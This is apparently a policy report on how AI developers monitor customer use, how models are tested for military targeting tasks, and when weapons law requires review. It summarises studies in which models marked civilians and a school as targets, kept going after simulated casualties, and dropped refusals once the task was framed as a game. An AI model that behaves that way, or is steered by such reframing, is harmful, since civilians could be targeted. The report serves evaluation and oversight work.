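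Anthropic found its best-known case by watching its own service. In September 2025 it noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, and traced it to a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), the company's September 2026 threat report documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys from one session to the next.

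The two Anthropic cases are the strongest argument for storing prompts because the evidence was a pattern across many requests. In the Google and Microsoft cases, the decisive evidence was on computers that no developer monitors, so a developer that kept every prompt for a year might still have needed the outside tip. The OpenAI case depended on luck as well as monitoring.

Companies choose which of these cases to publish and can't publish the ones they miss, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from the published cases. Those cases all involve spies, criminals or their tools. A public agency that used an accurate model to make bad decisions would not resemble them. It would open an account in its own name, pay its bills on time and send routine prompts.

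### The 30-day rule

Before June 2026, an organisation with a zero-retention agreement could use any generally available Claude model without leaving a stored copy of its prompts. On 9 June, Anthropic ended this for its most capable models. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* announced a 30-day storage requirement for prompts and outputs from Claude Mythos 5, which is available only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model with extra safeguards. *Covered Models* lists four more models added since, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The rule does not cover older models. It also applies when the covered models are used through cloud platforms, though on Bedrock and Google's platform the cloud company holds the stored data.

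Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. A person trying to get round a model's refusals may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, and an espionage campaign may run for weeks over several accounts. Somebody using a stolen key looks like the customer who owns it until their behaviour differs from the customer's usual pattern. A developer that checks each request separately and then discards it can't make these comparisons.

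The original terms let Anthropic's staff read a stored conversation only if it was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations, using software that prevented copying and kept a log they could not alter. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days, with exceptions for safety investigations and legal obligations.

People still need to review what automated checks flag, because most flags can be wrong when attackers are rare. Suppose 100,000 organisations use a model and ten of them are carrying out serious attacks. A detector that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag nine attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. If nobody reads the underlying text, the developer must either ignore nearly all the flags or cut off many innocent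 customers.

Large customers objected to letting Anthropic hold the text. On 14 September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that firms doing sensitive work were demanding new guarantees, using the models less, or dropping them. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) says only that the firms could take these steps. 李's *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用，微软借机争夺企业客户* summarises The Information's report in Chinese and gives the details for each firm.

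Palantir stopped offering Fable to customers through its platform. It wanted a promise of zero retention that Anthropic could not later withdraw, and in the meantime it obtained OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on zero-retention terms. Nvidia kept Fable for less sensitive tasks, such as open-source software, and used its own Nemotron models for jobs like monitoring its supply chain. Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, barred employees from using Fable for work involving proprietary cybersecurity software. An unnamed American utility dropped plans to test Fable on core power infrastructure after Anthropic refused to make an irrevocable promise, but kept using Anthropic's products in finance and personnel.

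These customers mostly worried about trade secrets. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, they feared that the AI companies would train models on their intellectual property. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that they do not do this by default under their business contracts. Both do collect metadata, which is information about how a customer uses a service rather than the text itself. OpenAI told customers that it used the metadata to understand how people use its services, but 李 reports that its research chief, Mark Chen, said some of it also went into improving models. That gives customers some reason to be suspicious about metadata, but it is not evidence that Anthropic trained on prompts it had stored for safety. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that even zero retention does not guarantee that the companies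 discard the reasoning a model generates from a customer's material.

### Monitoring in the customer's own cloud

Anthropic decided to keep the 30 days of data but let customers store it on their own servers. The Stack reported in August that Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, had appeared to confirm the plan a day after OpenAI described similar technology. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) set out the design on 1 September, after work with more than 100 customers. Eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention until the new system was ready. Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported that the option to store prompts and responses this way became available on 23 November.

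With all the options turned on, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works roughly as follows.

1. The customer sends requests to Claude, and classifiers check each one as it arrives.
2. The prompts and outputs go into storage in the customer's own cloud account, and the customer holds the encryption keys.
3. Automated software reads a moving window of this stored traffic. It looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen keys or passwords. It can also pick up an AI agent that has gone beyond what its user intended, for example by breaking into a database.
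4. If the software finds a worrying pattern, it writes an alert, called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses.
5. The customer's security team collects the alert, looks at the underlying conversations and decides what to do.

Anthropic's staff do not read the conversations. On Bedrock and on deployments that Google manages, Pogorelec explains, the cloud company also runs the monitoring, and the data never leaves its environment. Some customers had strong reasons to want to do the human review themselves. Lawyers must protect privileged material, and drug companies hold safety reports that only certain employees may see. Bank security chiefs helped decide "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", a phrase quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

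A developer that supplies the customer directly can still see the account, the payments and the volume of use, and its classifiers and enforcement systems still cover all traffic. Anthropic can also change or withdraw the interim zero-retention arrangement if it finds misuse. But the alerts from the longer-term monitoring go straight to the customer, and Anthropic's announcement mentions no duty for the customer to report what its team finds. Without such reports, Anthropic would struggle to tell a false alarm from a real attack that the team had stopped or ignored.

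This division of work makes sense for a stolen key or a misbehaving agent, because the customer is the victim, has a strong reason to act on the alert, and knows better than Anthropic which activity is normal. The design fails if the customer is the wrongdoer. In the version of the benefits case where a minister has told the agency to target an ethnic minority, an alert would go to the people carrying out the order.

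The monitoring would probably not raise an alert, because it looks for cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials, and a summary of somebody's bank statements resembles none of them. The agency might not even be using a covered model, since summarising letters does not require the most capable one, and with an older model it could keep zero retention in full. The 30-day rule was a serious attempt to let developers see more, but it was aimed at people who use a model as a weapon, so it would do little to help a developer find out whether its customers' ordinary software treated people decently.

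### Whether developers should look harder

People outside the contract have the most to gain from monitoring. A claimant cannot inspect the agency's software, and the victim of an online attack cannot control what the attacker's supplier stores. A developer that serves thousands of organisations can also notice the same odd behaviour across several accounts, which no single customer could. Storing data in each customer's own cloud may make it harder to compare accounts, particularly if different companies run the monitoring.

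It can also harm the same people. The claimant's file contains her tenancy agreement and a letter about her brother's loan. She gave these to a benefits agency, not an AI company, and somebody could steal each additional stored copy or demand it in court. Deletion after 30 days and strict controls on reviewers reduce this risk but don't remove it. Automated review is less intrusive than having strangers read the file, but as the calculation above suggests, it works poorly unless a person eventually looks at some of what it flags.

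Strict monitoring may also drive customers to alternatives where the developer sees less. Nvidia could turn to its own models. Northrop Grumman, a weapons manufacturer, has long run open-source models on servers with no internet connection, and Microsoft has pitched at least one large customer an AI system that would run entirely on private servers, according to 李. Defence and energy firms are among the customers most able to leave, and mistakes in their systems can be especially dangerous. This is a good argument against demanding every prompt from every customer, but a weaker one against asking for any information at all. Most customers cannot build a frontier model of their own, and the utility that refused to put Fable near its power infrastructure kept using Anthropic's products elsewhere.

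Legal tests that depend on knowledge, such as the one for aiding and abetting, give developers a reason of their own to avoid learning how their models are used, and zero retention lets them do so while pleasing the customer. This incentive does not explain everything developers do, since in June Anthropic chose to store more data from its most valuable customers, and some of them used its flagship model less as a result. Anthropic later gave up mainly its own staff's ability to read the flagged text. Confidentiality is enough to explain that change, but the effect on Anthropic's knowledge is the same as if it had wanted to avoid finding out.

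The developer can avoid some of this conflict by asking about the system instead of reading its traffic. Anthropic already does this for security professionals who apply for access through its Cyber Verification Program. They identify their organisation and the person applying, describe their security work and confirm that they have the required security controls. A similar form for decision-support systems could ask who acts on the output, how quickly, and what an affected person can do about a mistake, none of which appears in a prompt.

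Applicants can lie on a form, or answer honestly and later change their plans. The developer could check some answers against information it already holds. If an integrator described a trial with 200 files and then sent 20,000 a month, the developer could see the difference in the integrator's bill without opening any claimant's bank statements.

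## How much can testing the model alone reveal?

A developer that knows little about its customers' systems can still test its own model before supplying it. In a *component test*, researchers give tasks to the model alone, outside any customer's product. A *system test* runs the finished product with its real data, interface and users. Three studies of military tasks illustrate what component tests can find. One measured how well models can do the work, another whether they agree to do it, and the third what they choose when they have other options.

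### How well the model can do the work

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) reports tests of two skills: finding people and writing software for weapons.

The tests of finding people are based on parts of the job of a targeter, an intelligence analyst who identifies and locates people. In one, models read simulated posts from WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook, worked out which accounts belonged to the same person, and sorted the people by how much they would interest an investigator. Anthropic generated 200 such tasks, set in protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. Claude Mythos Preview did best at both linking accounts and sorting people. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, linked accounts about as well as the leading models on easy and medium cases, but fell behind when the evidence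 was noisier and the simulated people were more careful.

The median case contained about 37,000 words. Anthropic estimates that a human analyst would need two and a half hours to read that much, and far longer to analyse it. Mythos Preview produced its complete assessment in about 11 minutes on average. No analysts worked through the same cases, so the comparison covers only speed, not accuracy.

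Other tests used real material, including 6,000 Flickr photographs that models had to locate without metadata or a search tool. Models also located the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of their posts, with a median error of 20 to 31 km. Because the Twitter dataset is old and public, the models might have memorised it. To check, Anthropic gave them the users' pseudonyms without the posts, and no model could locate anyone.

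For the weapons tests, models wrote flight software for a small simulated drone. In the main test, the drone started 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle, which a box marked in the first camera frame. The software had to track the vehicle and fly the drone into it. After each launch, the model received the results and could revise its code, with a maximum of 12 launches. The nine settings varied the vehicle's movement, colour and surroundings.

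| Model | Median error in locating a photograph | Hits on a parked, brightly coloured car | Hits across all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 70% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 53% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 80% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 5% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 15% | 1.6% |

The models' ranking changes with the task. Mythos Preview was the best at locating photographs, while Opus 5 wrote the best drone software, partly because it built a small physics model to test its code before using a launch. A developer that ranked its models by general ability and tested only the top one would have missed this. Hit rates fell sharply in harder conditions. When the car's colour blended into the background, only Opus 5 hit it, in 8% of launches.

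Anthropic acknowledges that its simulated social media posts are artificial in places and that nothing replaces testing a weapon in hardware. In the drone tests, the simulated scenery is simpler than a real landscape, which makes some of the work easier, but the drone's camera is worse than many that armies use. The models also worked without the internet or human help, so Anthropic treats the drone results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do. The tests did not measure how much better a real attacker would do with a model than without one.

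These results are good enough to decide whether a model needs safeguards. Anthropic had already found customers misusing Claude for weapons work and had built classifiers to block such requests, and it did not need to know about any finished weapon to do so. A lawful operator instead needs to know how often the model will be wrong at the operator's own task. A median error of 37 km is far better than the 151 km that top players of the geography game GeoGuessr achieved on a similar task, but it is still too large to identify a building.

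### Whether the model agrees, and whether it notices a school

A capable model might still refuse. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, published by the evaluation company Vals AI on 17 November 2026, reports tests of 14 models from eight developers on drone and satellite images. The researchers asked the models to mark targets or report people, which would produce information that a weapons system could use. They never asked a model to decide on a strike, which models typically refuse to do.

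The models rarely refused. In generated images of a battlefield in eastern Ukraine, they often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets. In another test, a model reported whether it could see a person below a drone, and each "yes" led to a simulated strike and a picture of the result. Most models carried on after seeing casualties. *ИИ выбирает мирных жителей для ударов. Достаточно назвать войну игрой* (Antipov, 2026) describes one run in which Claude Opus 5.5 stopped only after its reports had led to eight simulated strikes, whose victims included children.

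When models refused, the researchers could usually change their behaviour by presenting the task as a game. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target in 6% of the drone trials under the plain instruction and in 92% when the researchers said the images came from a game. This is probably the study's most useful finding for a developer, because the integrator writes the instructions, so a refusal rate measured with one wording is weak evidence of how the model will behave in someone else's product.

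The third test used real satellite images of Minab, taken in 2024 and 2025, before the strike on the school. The models had to mark and prioritise targets in an area that contained the school and the neighbouring base. The fence between them was already in place, and Antipov reports that the more detailed images showed children in a playground.

Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 22 of 32 trials (69%) without the game story and 23 of 32 with it, so the story made no real difference to this model. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that three OpenAI models never marked the school under the plain instruction, but did so in 28%, 34% and 41% of trials with the game story. An older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, marked it in only 6%.

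With 32 trials, the 69% has a wide margin of error from chance alone (roughly 51% to 82%). The trials also concern a single school, so they cannot give a rate for schools in general.

The low scores are harder to interpret than the high ones. A model may leave the school unmarked because it recognises it as a school, or because it marks nothing at all. NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked a target in 6% of the satellite trials and Opus 5.5 in 92%. Opus 4.5 could hardly have marked the school often, even if it was poor at recognising schools. If both figures for Opus 5.5 come from the same trials, it included the school about three times out of four when it marked anything. This suggests a problem with recognition or caution as well as with willingness to mark targets.

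The real strike reportedly resulted mainly from problems with the military's records, as The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also describes. A test closer to that case would give a model the outdated record and recent pictures, then measure how often it pointed out the conflict between them. Any developer could run that test without access to a classified network.

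Vals AI does not claim to have measured targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict or performance in American military work. It considered general-purpose models too slow for live targeting at the time, and was more worried that people would use them to label footage for training specialised systems.

No classifier blocked any of the company's requests, although Anthropic had announced new classifiers two months earlier. Anthropic built those classifiers to catch requests to develop weapons, not requests to mark people in a photograph. It told TechCrunch that the tested examples broke its rules and that it was working on more safeguards. A military customer might instead want a model that rarely refuses, as the Pentagon did when it asked OpenAI for such a tool, so even a precise refusal rate does not show whether the model is suitable.

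### What the model chooses when the labels are clear

In the Minab test, a model had to work out that a building was a school. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, removed that difficulty by giving models a menu of plainly named targets. It ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

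Each crisis involves six invented countries in an air conflict, all run by the same model. In each of 14 turns, every country chooses up to three actions from a list of 30, ranging from sending messages to bombing. Five of the actions are strikes on military targets, five are on sites with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations, and five are on purely civilian sites, such as a refugee camp or a hospital. For each strike in the last two groups, Drinkall estimated civilian deaths by averaging the deaths in three real attacks of that type. The estimates run from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

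The main measure is the average number of strikes on purely civilian targets per simulation:

civilian target rate = (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_R) / R

where R is the number of simulations and C is the count of such strikes in each. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Every model attacked civilian targets in some runs, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%, which would be 5 and 20 of a model's 30 runs. The expected deaths per strike on a civilian or mixed-use site also rose as the crises went on, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

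Six countries with three actions each per turn can make up to 252 choices in a 14-turn run, so Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes are only about 1.4% of the possible total. Someone testing single decisions could easily miss a tendency that appears in a large share of full-length runs, and could not see the late escalation. Developers therefore have good reason to test long sequences, particularly if they sell models as agents.

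The study's numbers are useful mainly for comparing models. Drinkall acknowledges that the estimates of expected deaths are rough and ignore factors such as warnings and the time of day. The models tested are now old. In the simulation, they command whole countries and no officer can overrule them, whereas a decision-support system only makes recommendations. Drinkall considers it plausible that the same tendencies would survive retraining for military use, but did not test this.

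Even so, a nearly fourfold difference between models under identical conditions weakens the defence that a customer could have used a competitor's model instead. If the competitor's model picks a quarter as many civilian targets, the harm would not have been the same. Testing the model alone is the cheapest way to find this out.

### What happens outside the model

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, think that testing the model alone examines the wrong object. In *Testing the Limits*, they want evaluators to test the model together with its data, its interface, the people who use it, the command structure and the speed of the work. Israeli soldiers reportedly had as little as 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000, and the US struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of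 the war with Iran. An unhurried laboratory test cannot measure how many mistakes people will notice under those conditions.

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, describes a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed 10 civilians after a misidentification. Both happened before armed forces had language models like Claude, so a targeting system could still fail even if its model were flawless.

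In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) describe how errors build up between a system's components. They define a *cascade* as the process by which components pass inputs and outputs to one another, each changing what the next receives. Their example is a company's mental health chatbot.

1. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed".
2. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights.
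3. A separate AI service reads all this and classifies it as a crisis.
4. The company's server sends a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply.
5. The company ends up with a formal report on somebody who was having a bad afternoon.

A test of the language model would find nothing wrong, because its reply suited the crisis described in its input. A test of the whole chatbot might reveal the overreaction but not where it began. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to follow data through the points where components meet, as well as test models. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often cascades occur or how large they are. They also acknowledge that one component can weaken another's error instead of amplifying it, as a human check is meant to do.

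### One model with four error rates

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 targets a day and 5% of them are wrong. Reviewers check each proposal and, to keep the arithmetic simple, never reject a correct one. If e is the model's error rate and c is the share of its mistakes that the reviewers catch, then

share of approved targets that are wrong = e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

The catch rates below are invented, since nobody has published real ones for these systems. In the last row, the second reviewer sees only what the first has approved.

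| Check on each proposal | Mistakes caught | Mistakes approved per day | Approved targets that are wrong | Reviewers' hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50 | 5.0% | 0 |
| One reviewer, 20 seconds | 10% | 45 | 4.5% | 6 |
| One reviewer, five minutes with recent images | 70% | 15 | 1.6% | 83 |
| Two independent reviewers, five minutes each | 91% | 4.5 | 0.5% | 164 |

The developer would measure a 5% error rate in every case, but the finished system's error rate varies about tenfold, depending mostly on how much staff time the operator is willing to pay for.

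The figure in the last row holds only if the two reviewers are independent. If both consult the same outdated database, the second will miss most of what the first missed. The error rate would then stay near 1.6%, even though the work has doubled.

A better model can even make the system worse, though the developer's tests would show a clear improvement. Suppose the developer halves the error rate to 2.5%, and the operator cuts the check from five minutes to 20 seconds in response. The model now makes 25 mistakes a day instead of 50, but the reviewers catch only 10% of them. Between 22 and 23 get through, compared with 15 under the old model and the slower check.

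Anthropic says that its models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute replies that they must then be too unreliable for decision support as well, because the main difference is a human in the loop who is likely to suffer from *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion. By the same arithmetic, Khlaaf is nearly right about a 20-second check, since 4.5% is hardly better than 5%, but two careful reviewers make a large difference. So whether Anthropic can consistently refuse one use and accept the other depends on a catch rate that it cannot observe.

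### Dividing the tests between developer and integrator

The developer is best placed to test whatever stays the same across customers. It can measure how well the model performs a type of task, how much rewording a request changes whether the model refuses, and how the model handles sources that contradict each other. It can report these results by condition instead of as one average, so that an integrator working with poor images has the error rate for poor images.

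By testing the model alone, a developer can also compare versions. Opus 4.6 marked the Minab school in 6% of trials and Opus 5.5 in 69%. An integrator might be able to replace one with the other without changing the rest of its software, but its earlier system tests would no longer describe the system it was running. The developer can discover such a change before release and warn every customer at once.

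Only the integrator, working with the operator's staff, can find out how old the records are, what the screen draws attention to and how many mistakes people catch at the real pace of work. Such testing can be demanding. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that the self-driving car company Waymo collected years of driving data and ran rigorous evaluations under human supervision, and its cars still operate only in limited, carefully mapped places. No developer could test a general-purpose model that thoroughly for every use its customers might find.

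Integrators sometimes measure the wrong thing. Shoker and Dorsey mention a Pentagon report that credits an AI assistant with a 97% cut in the time needed to validate information about civilians during an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified this figure, and it measures speed, so the assistant might have helped people find mistakes sooner or just approve the information sooner. To tell the two apart, the testers could plant known mistakes among the real cases and count how many the reviewers stopped.

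The same method would work in the benefits agency. The integrator could add 20 invented files, each missing a letter, to the 400 the official sees each month, and block any resulting payment orders. If the official approved 18 of the 20 suspensions, the catch rate would be 10%. The developer could not run this test itself, but it could ask for the result before renewing the contract.

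## When does weapons law require a general-purpose part to be reviewed or controlled?

The main rule requiring states to check whether new weapons are lawful is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions' protections for victims of war. The duty falls on the state that wants the weapon rather than on the company that makes it, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software that only gives advice. Arms-control treaties and export laws affect suppliers more directly, and have long separated the chemicals and electronic parts that anyone may sell from those that need a licence.

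### What a weapons review involves

Under Article 36, a state must review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts, and decide whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains that the state cannot adopt a weapon if every use would be unlawful, but if only some uses would be, the reviewer restricts how the armed forces may use it.

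The review covers all the international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law, but not ethics, cost or effectiveness. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use and does not have to consider possible misuse. The treaty sets no procedure, so a standing committee, a single defence official or even a commander with a legal adviser can do the review. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could review a complex AI system, because that takes technical as well as legal knowledge.

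Buchan's example of a conditional approval is an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately in other conditions. The reviewer can approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist of conditions. A reviewer could similarly approve a language model that summarises target files, on the condition that officers spend at least five minutes on each file and look at recent images. A developer can ask officers to work this way but, unlike the state, cannot order them to.

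A state's duty to review a weapon begins when it starts studying the weapon, which includes paying a company to research it or considering buying it. The first review can be brief, with a more thorough one as the project advances. A buyer must also decide for itself whether a product is lawful, rather than adopt the opinion of the manufacturer or another state, partly because it may combine the product with equipment that the manufacturer never considered, as is almost certain with a general-purpose model.

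### Who has to carry one out

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but most of them probably do not comply with its requirement to review new weapons. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review them. Those countries usually keep the results secret, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the reviews are.

The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol. Both review weapons as a matter of national policy, but the US says it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law", the unwritten international law that binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) say in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that the duty arguably binds every state. The evidence for this is thin. Customary law depends on what states do and on their belief that the law requires it, but most parties to the Protocol seem not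 to carry out reviews, and neither the US nor Israel accepts that it has to.

A stronger argument relies on Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges parties, including the US, to respect the law of armed conflict and ensure respect for it. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, reason that a state that fields an AI system without assessing whether it can use the system lawfully has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. Buchan agrees that this implies some kind of review, but a narrower one than Article 36 requires, because it need only happen before the weapon enters service and need only cover the law of armed conflict. But Goussac and Liivoja point out that Common Article 1 is not limited to new weapons, means and methods, or to the time before deployment, so it suits software that advises people and changes after delivery.

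None of these rules puts a duty on a developer. During the negotiations over the Protocol, some states proposed an international body to assess new weapons, but the idea won little support (Lieber Institute, *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, 2025). The task stayed with each government. A company that trains a model and sells it on the open market therefore has no duty under the treaty to conduct a weapons review, even if it knows that an army is among its customers. The EU's AI Act does not impose this duty either, because it excludes systems that serve exclusively military purposes.

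A contract might oblige a developer to hand over test results or take part in the buyer's review, and national law might require it to get official approval before selling or exporting a product. On Buchan's reading, a government that examines a weapon to decide on an export licence is studying the weapon, and so must review it.

Ukraine offers an example of a government check on products before they reach soldiers. Its state-run programme Brave1 lets military units buy directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, report that a product apparently has to pass a legal and ethical review before Brave1 will fund or market it, though few details of that review are public. HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026) describes a meeting that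 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held in Kyiv in April 2026, where legal advisers, military practitioners and engineers discussed how to review weapons when their development is spread across many organisations.

### Whether advice counts

The Protocol doesn't define "weapon", "means of warfare" or "method of warfare". According to Klonowska (2022), the drafters left the terms open so that states could not avoid a review by giving a new device a new name.

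The term "weapon" usually covers things that can carry out an attack, along with other integral parts of a weapon system. The Netherlands and Switzerland have given the example of a targeting sensor installed in a missile system, which a state must consider when it reviews the missile system. By the same reasoning, a state would have to consider a model built into a missile's guidance as part of the missile's review, but would not need to review the model separately.

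*Means* of warfare is a wider term than *weapon*. In 2003 Justin McClelland, who reviewed weapons for the British armed forces, defined it as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. A *method* is a general way of using weapons, such as high-altitude bombing. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) find it unclear how far these terms cover decision-support systems, especially their software components. Claude was one such software component in Maven.

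The main proposals draw the line in different places.

- The ICRC would have states review decision-support systems that form part of a weapon platform, as means of warfare, and those that influence how forces use weapons, as methods.
- Buchan applies McClelland's definition. A system that supplies information for targeting is a means of warfare, even if people make the final decision. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate is not.
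- Klonowska's book chapter, *Article 36* (2022), sets four conditions, all of which a system must meet. It makes the law of armed conflict harder to apply, is integral to military decision-making, has a significant impact on operations, and contributes to critical offensive capabilities.
- US policy covers only weapons and weapon systems. A 1979 Army regulation limited the relevant components to those with a direct injuring or damaging effect.
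- The weapons lawyer Damian Copeland proposes a functional approach, which Goussac and Liivoja endorse. The state lists what the system does and reviews any function that international law regulates, whatever the system is called.

An army might use a language model to write a weekly digest of foreign news for headquarters. It might use the same model to summarise the intelligence file on each proposed target for the officer who approves strikes.

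| Approach | News digest | Summaries of target files |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Probably no review | Review, as part of a method of warfare |
| Buchan | No review | Review, as a means of warfare |
| Klonowska | No review, since decisions about force do not depend on it | Review if the summaries are integral to the officer's decision |
| US policy | No review | Probably no review, since the model injures nobody directly |
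| Functional approach | Probably no review | Review |

Klonowska's test is the hardest to apply in advance. In her view, a system's contribution can be significant because it filters information, as a summary does. A summary that leaves out a school can lead to an unlawful attack. But whether the model is integral depends on how officers come to use it. The army may expect them to read the whole file and treat the summary as a guide, then find three months later that they read only the summary. Buchan's test avoids this difficulty because it is met if the summaries feed into targeting.

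Buchan's distinction between targeting and tasks such as mapping was easier to apply when each program did one job. A general-purpose model might both describe a river crossing and compare two possible targets, so a reviewer cannot classify the whole model as one or the other. An army that buys a general assistant would have to decide which jobs its staff may give it, review those that affect targeting, and block the jobs it has not allowed.

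The US position is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 36, which lists means and methods of warfare alongside weapons. But the article doesn't bind the US, and under the Army's old definition the Pentagon could plausibly have added Claude to Maven without a weapons review of the model. Governments usually keep these reviews secret, so the lack of a published one doesn't show that none took place.

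Even a thorough review of the software might miss the main danger. Assaad and Dorsey conclude that Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that suggest people and buildings as possible targets, could both in principle pass an Article 36 review. They are concerned about how armies use such systems, above all the speed and the number of targets. Goussac and Liivoja likewise want reviewers to identify the conditions under which a system is lawful instead of just approving or rejecting its design. For a system like Gospel, a limit on how many targets each officer may approve in a day might matter more than any change to the software.

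### When a new model needs a new review

Article 36 applies only to "new" weapons, means and methods, and developers release new models every few months. Buchan argues that an existing system becomes new when someone materially changes it, and that states need not review AI systems continuously. Software that defends a state's own network needs another review if engineers adapt it to attack the enemy's network, but a drone doesn't need one just because it becomes smaller and lighter.

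The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) suggests a similar test, taken from an expert manual on the law of cyber operations. Under this test, a system needs a new review after a significant change, but not after a minor one that doesn't alter its operational effects. Britain has a stricter published policy, in which it promises a further review after any change in a system's use or capability. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their time in service.

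Software is sometimes put to a new use without being changed. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and Assaad and Dorsey note that operators' experiments later turned it into a targeting tool. Approval to use it for video analysis would not have covered its use for targeting.

Replacing a model may change a system's behaviour even when its function stays the same, as it did between the two versions of Claude Opus that Vals AI tested on images of Minab. A reviewer who looked only at function would find no material change in such a swap, even though the effects would differ greatly. Effects are the better test for language models, because a reviewer can't tell from the version number or the system's function how a model will treat a school.

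The state could keep the tests from the first review, run them on each new version, and reopen the legal question if the results moved past a limit set beforehand, so lawyers wouldn't need to start again with every release. The difference between the two Opus versions would exceed any sensible limit. By the same standard, replacing Claude in Maven called for at least repeating the tests.

The state also has to know that the model has changed. A customer with hosted access may depend on the developer to announce when it releases a new version or retires an old one. On a closed network, the customer can keep the old version until the review is finished. The June presidential memo against unapproved changes to military models could also help reviewers.

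### What a buyer can demand

A state has the legal duty to conduct the review, but it often cannot complete it without help from the developer, which has the test data and the engineers who understand the product. Goussac and Liivoja list obstacles to sharing this knowledge: trade secrets, fear of liability, classified information and a shortage of technical expertise among reviewers. Contract terms can also prevent the developer from sharing its data.

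Goussac and Boulanin, in a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), see procurement as the best time to deal with these obstacles. They examined policy documents, interviewed officials and other experts, and compared recent reforms in Ukraine, the US and the UK, without presenting the three as typical. Before inviting bids, a state can turn general principles into testable requirements. The contract can oblige the supplier to provide the documents that a legal review needs, back up its performance claims, and accept further assessment as the system changes. They also urge states to publish the error rates they will accept and the tests they expect, so that companies can design for them from the start.

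Paperwork from the supplier isn't enough. Goussac and Boulanin insist that states should keep their own capacity to check suppliers' claims, or hire evaluators they trust. They also want officials to ask whether they need AI for the task, and to settle who is responsible for each decision. Closer contact with suppliers could help states check their claims, but it could also let companies shape what the military thinks it needs.

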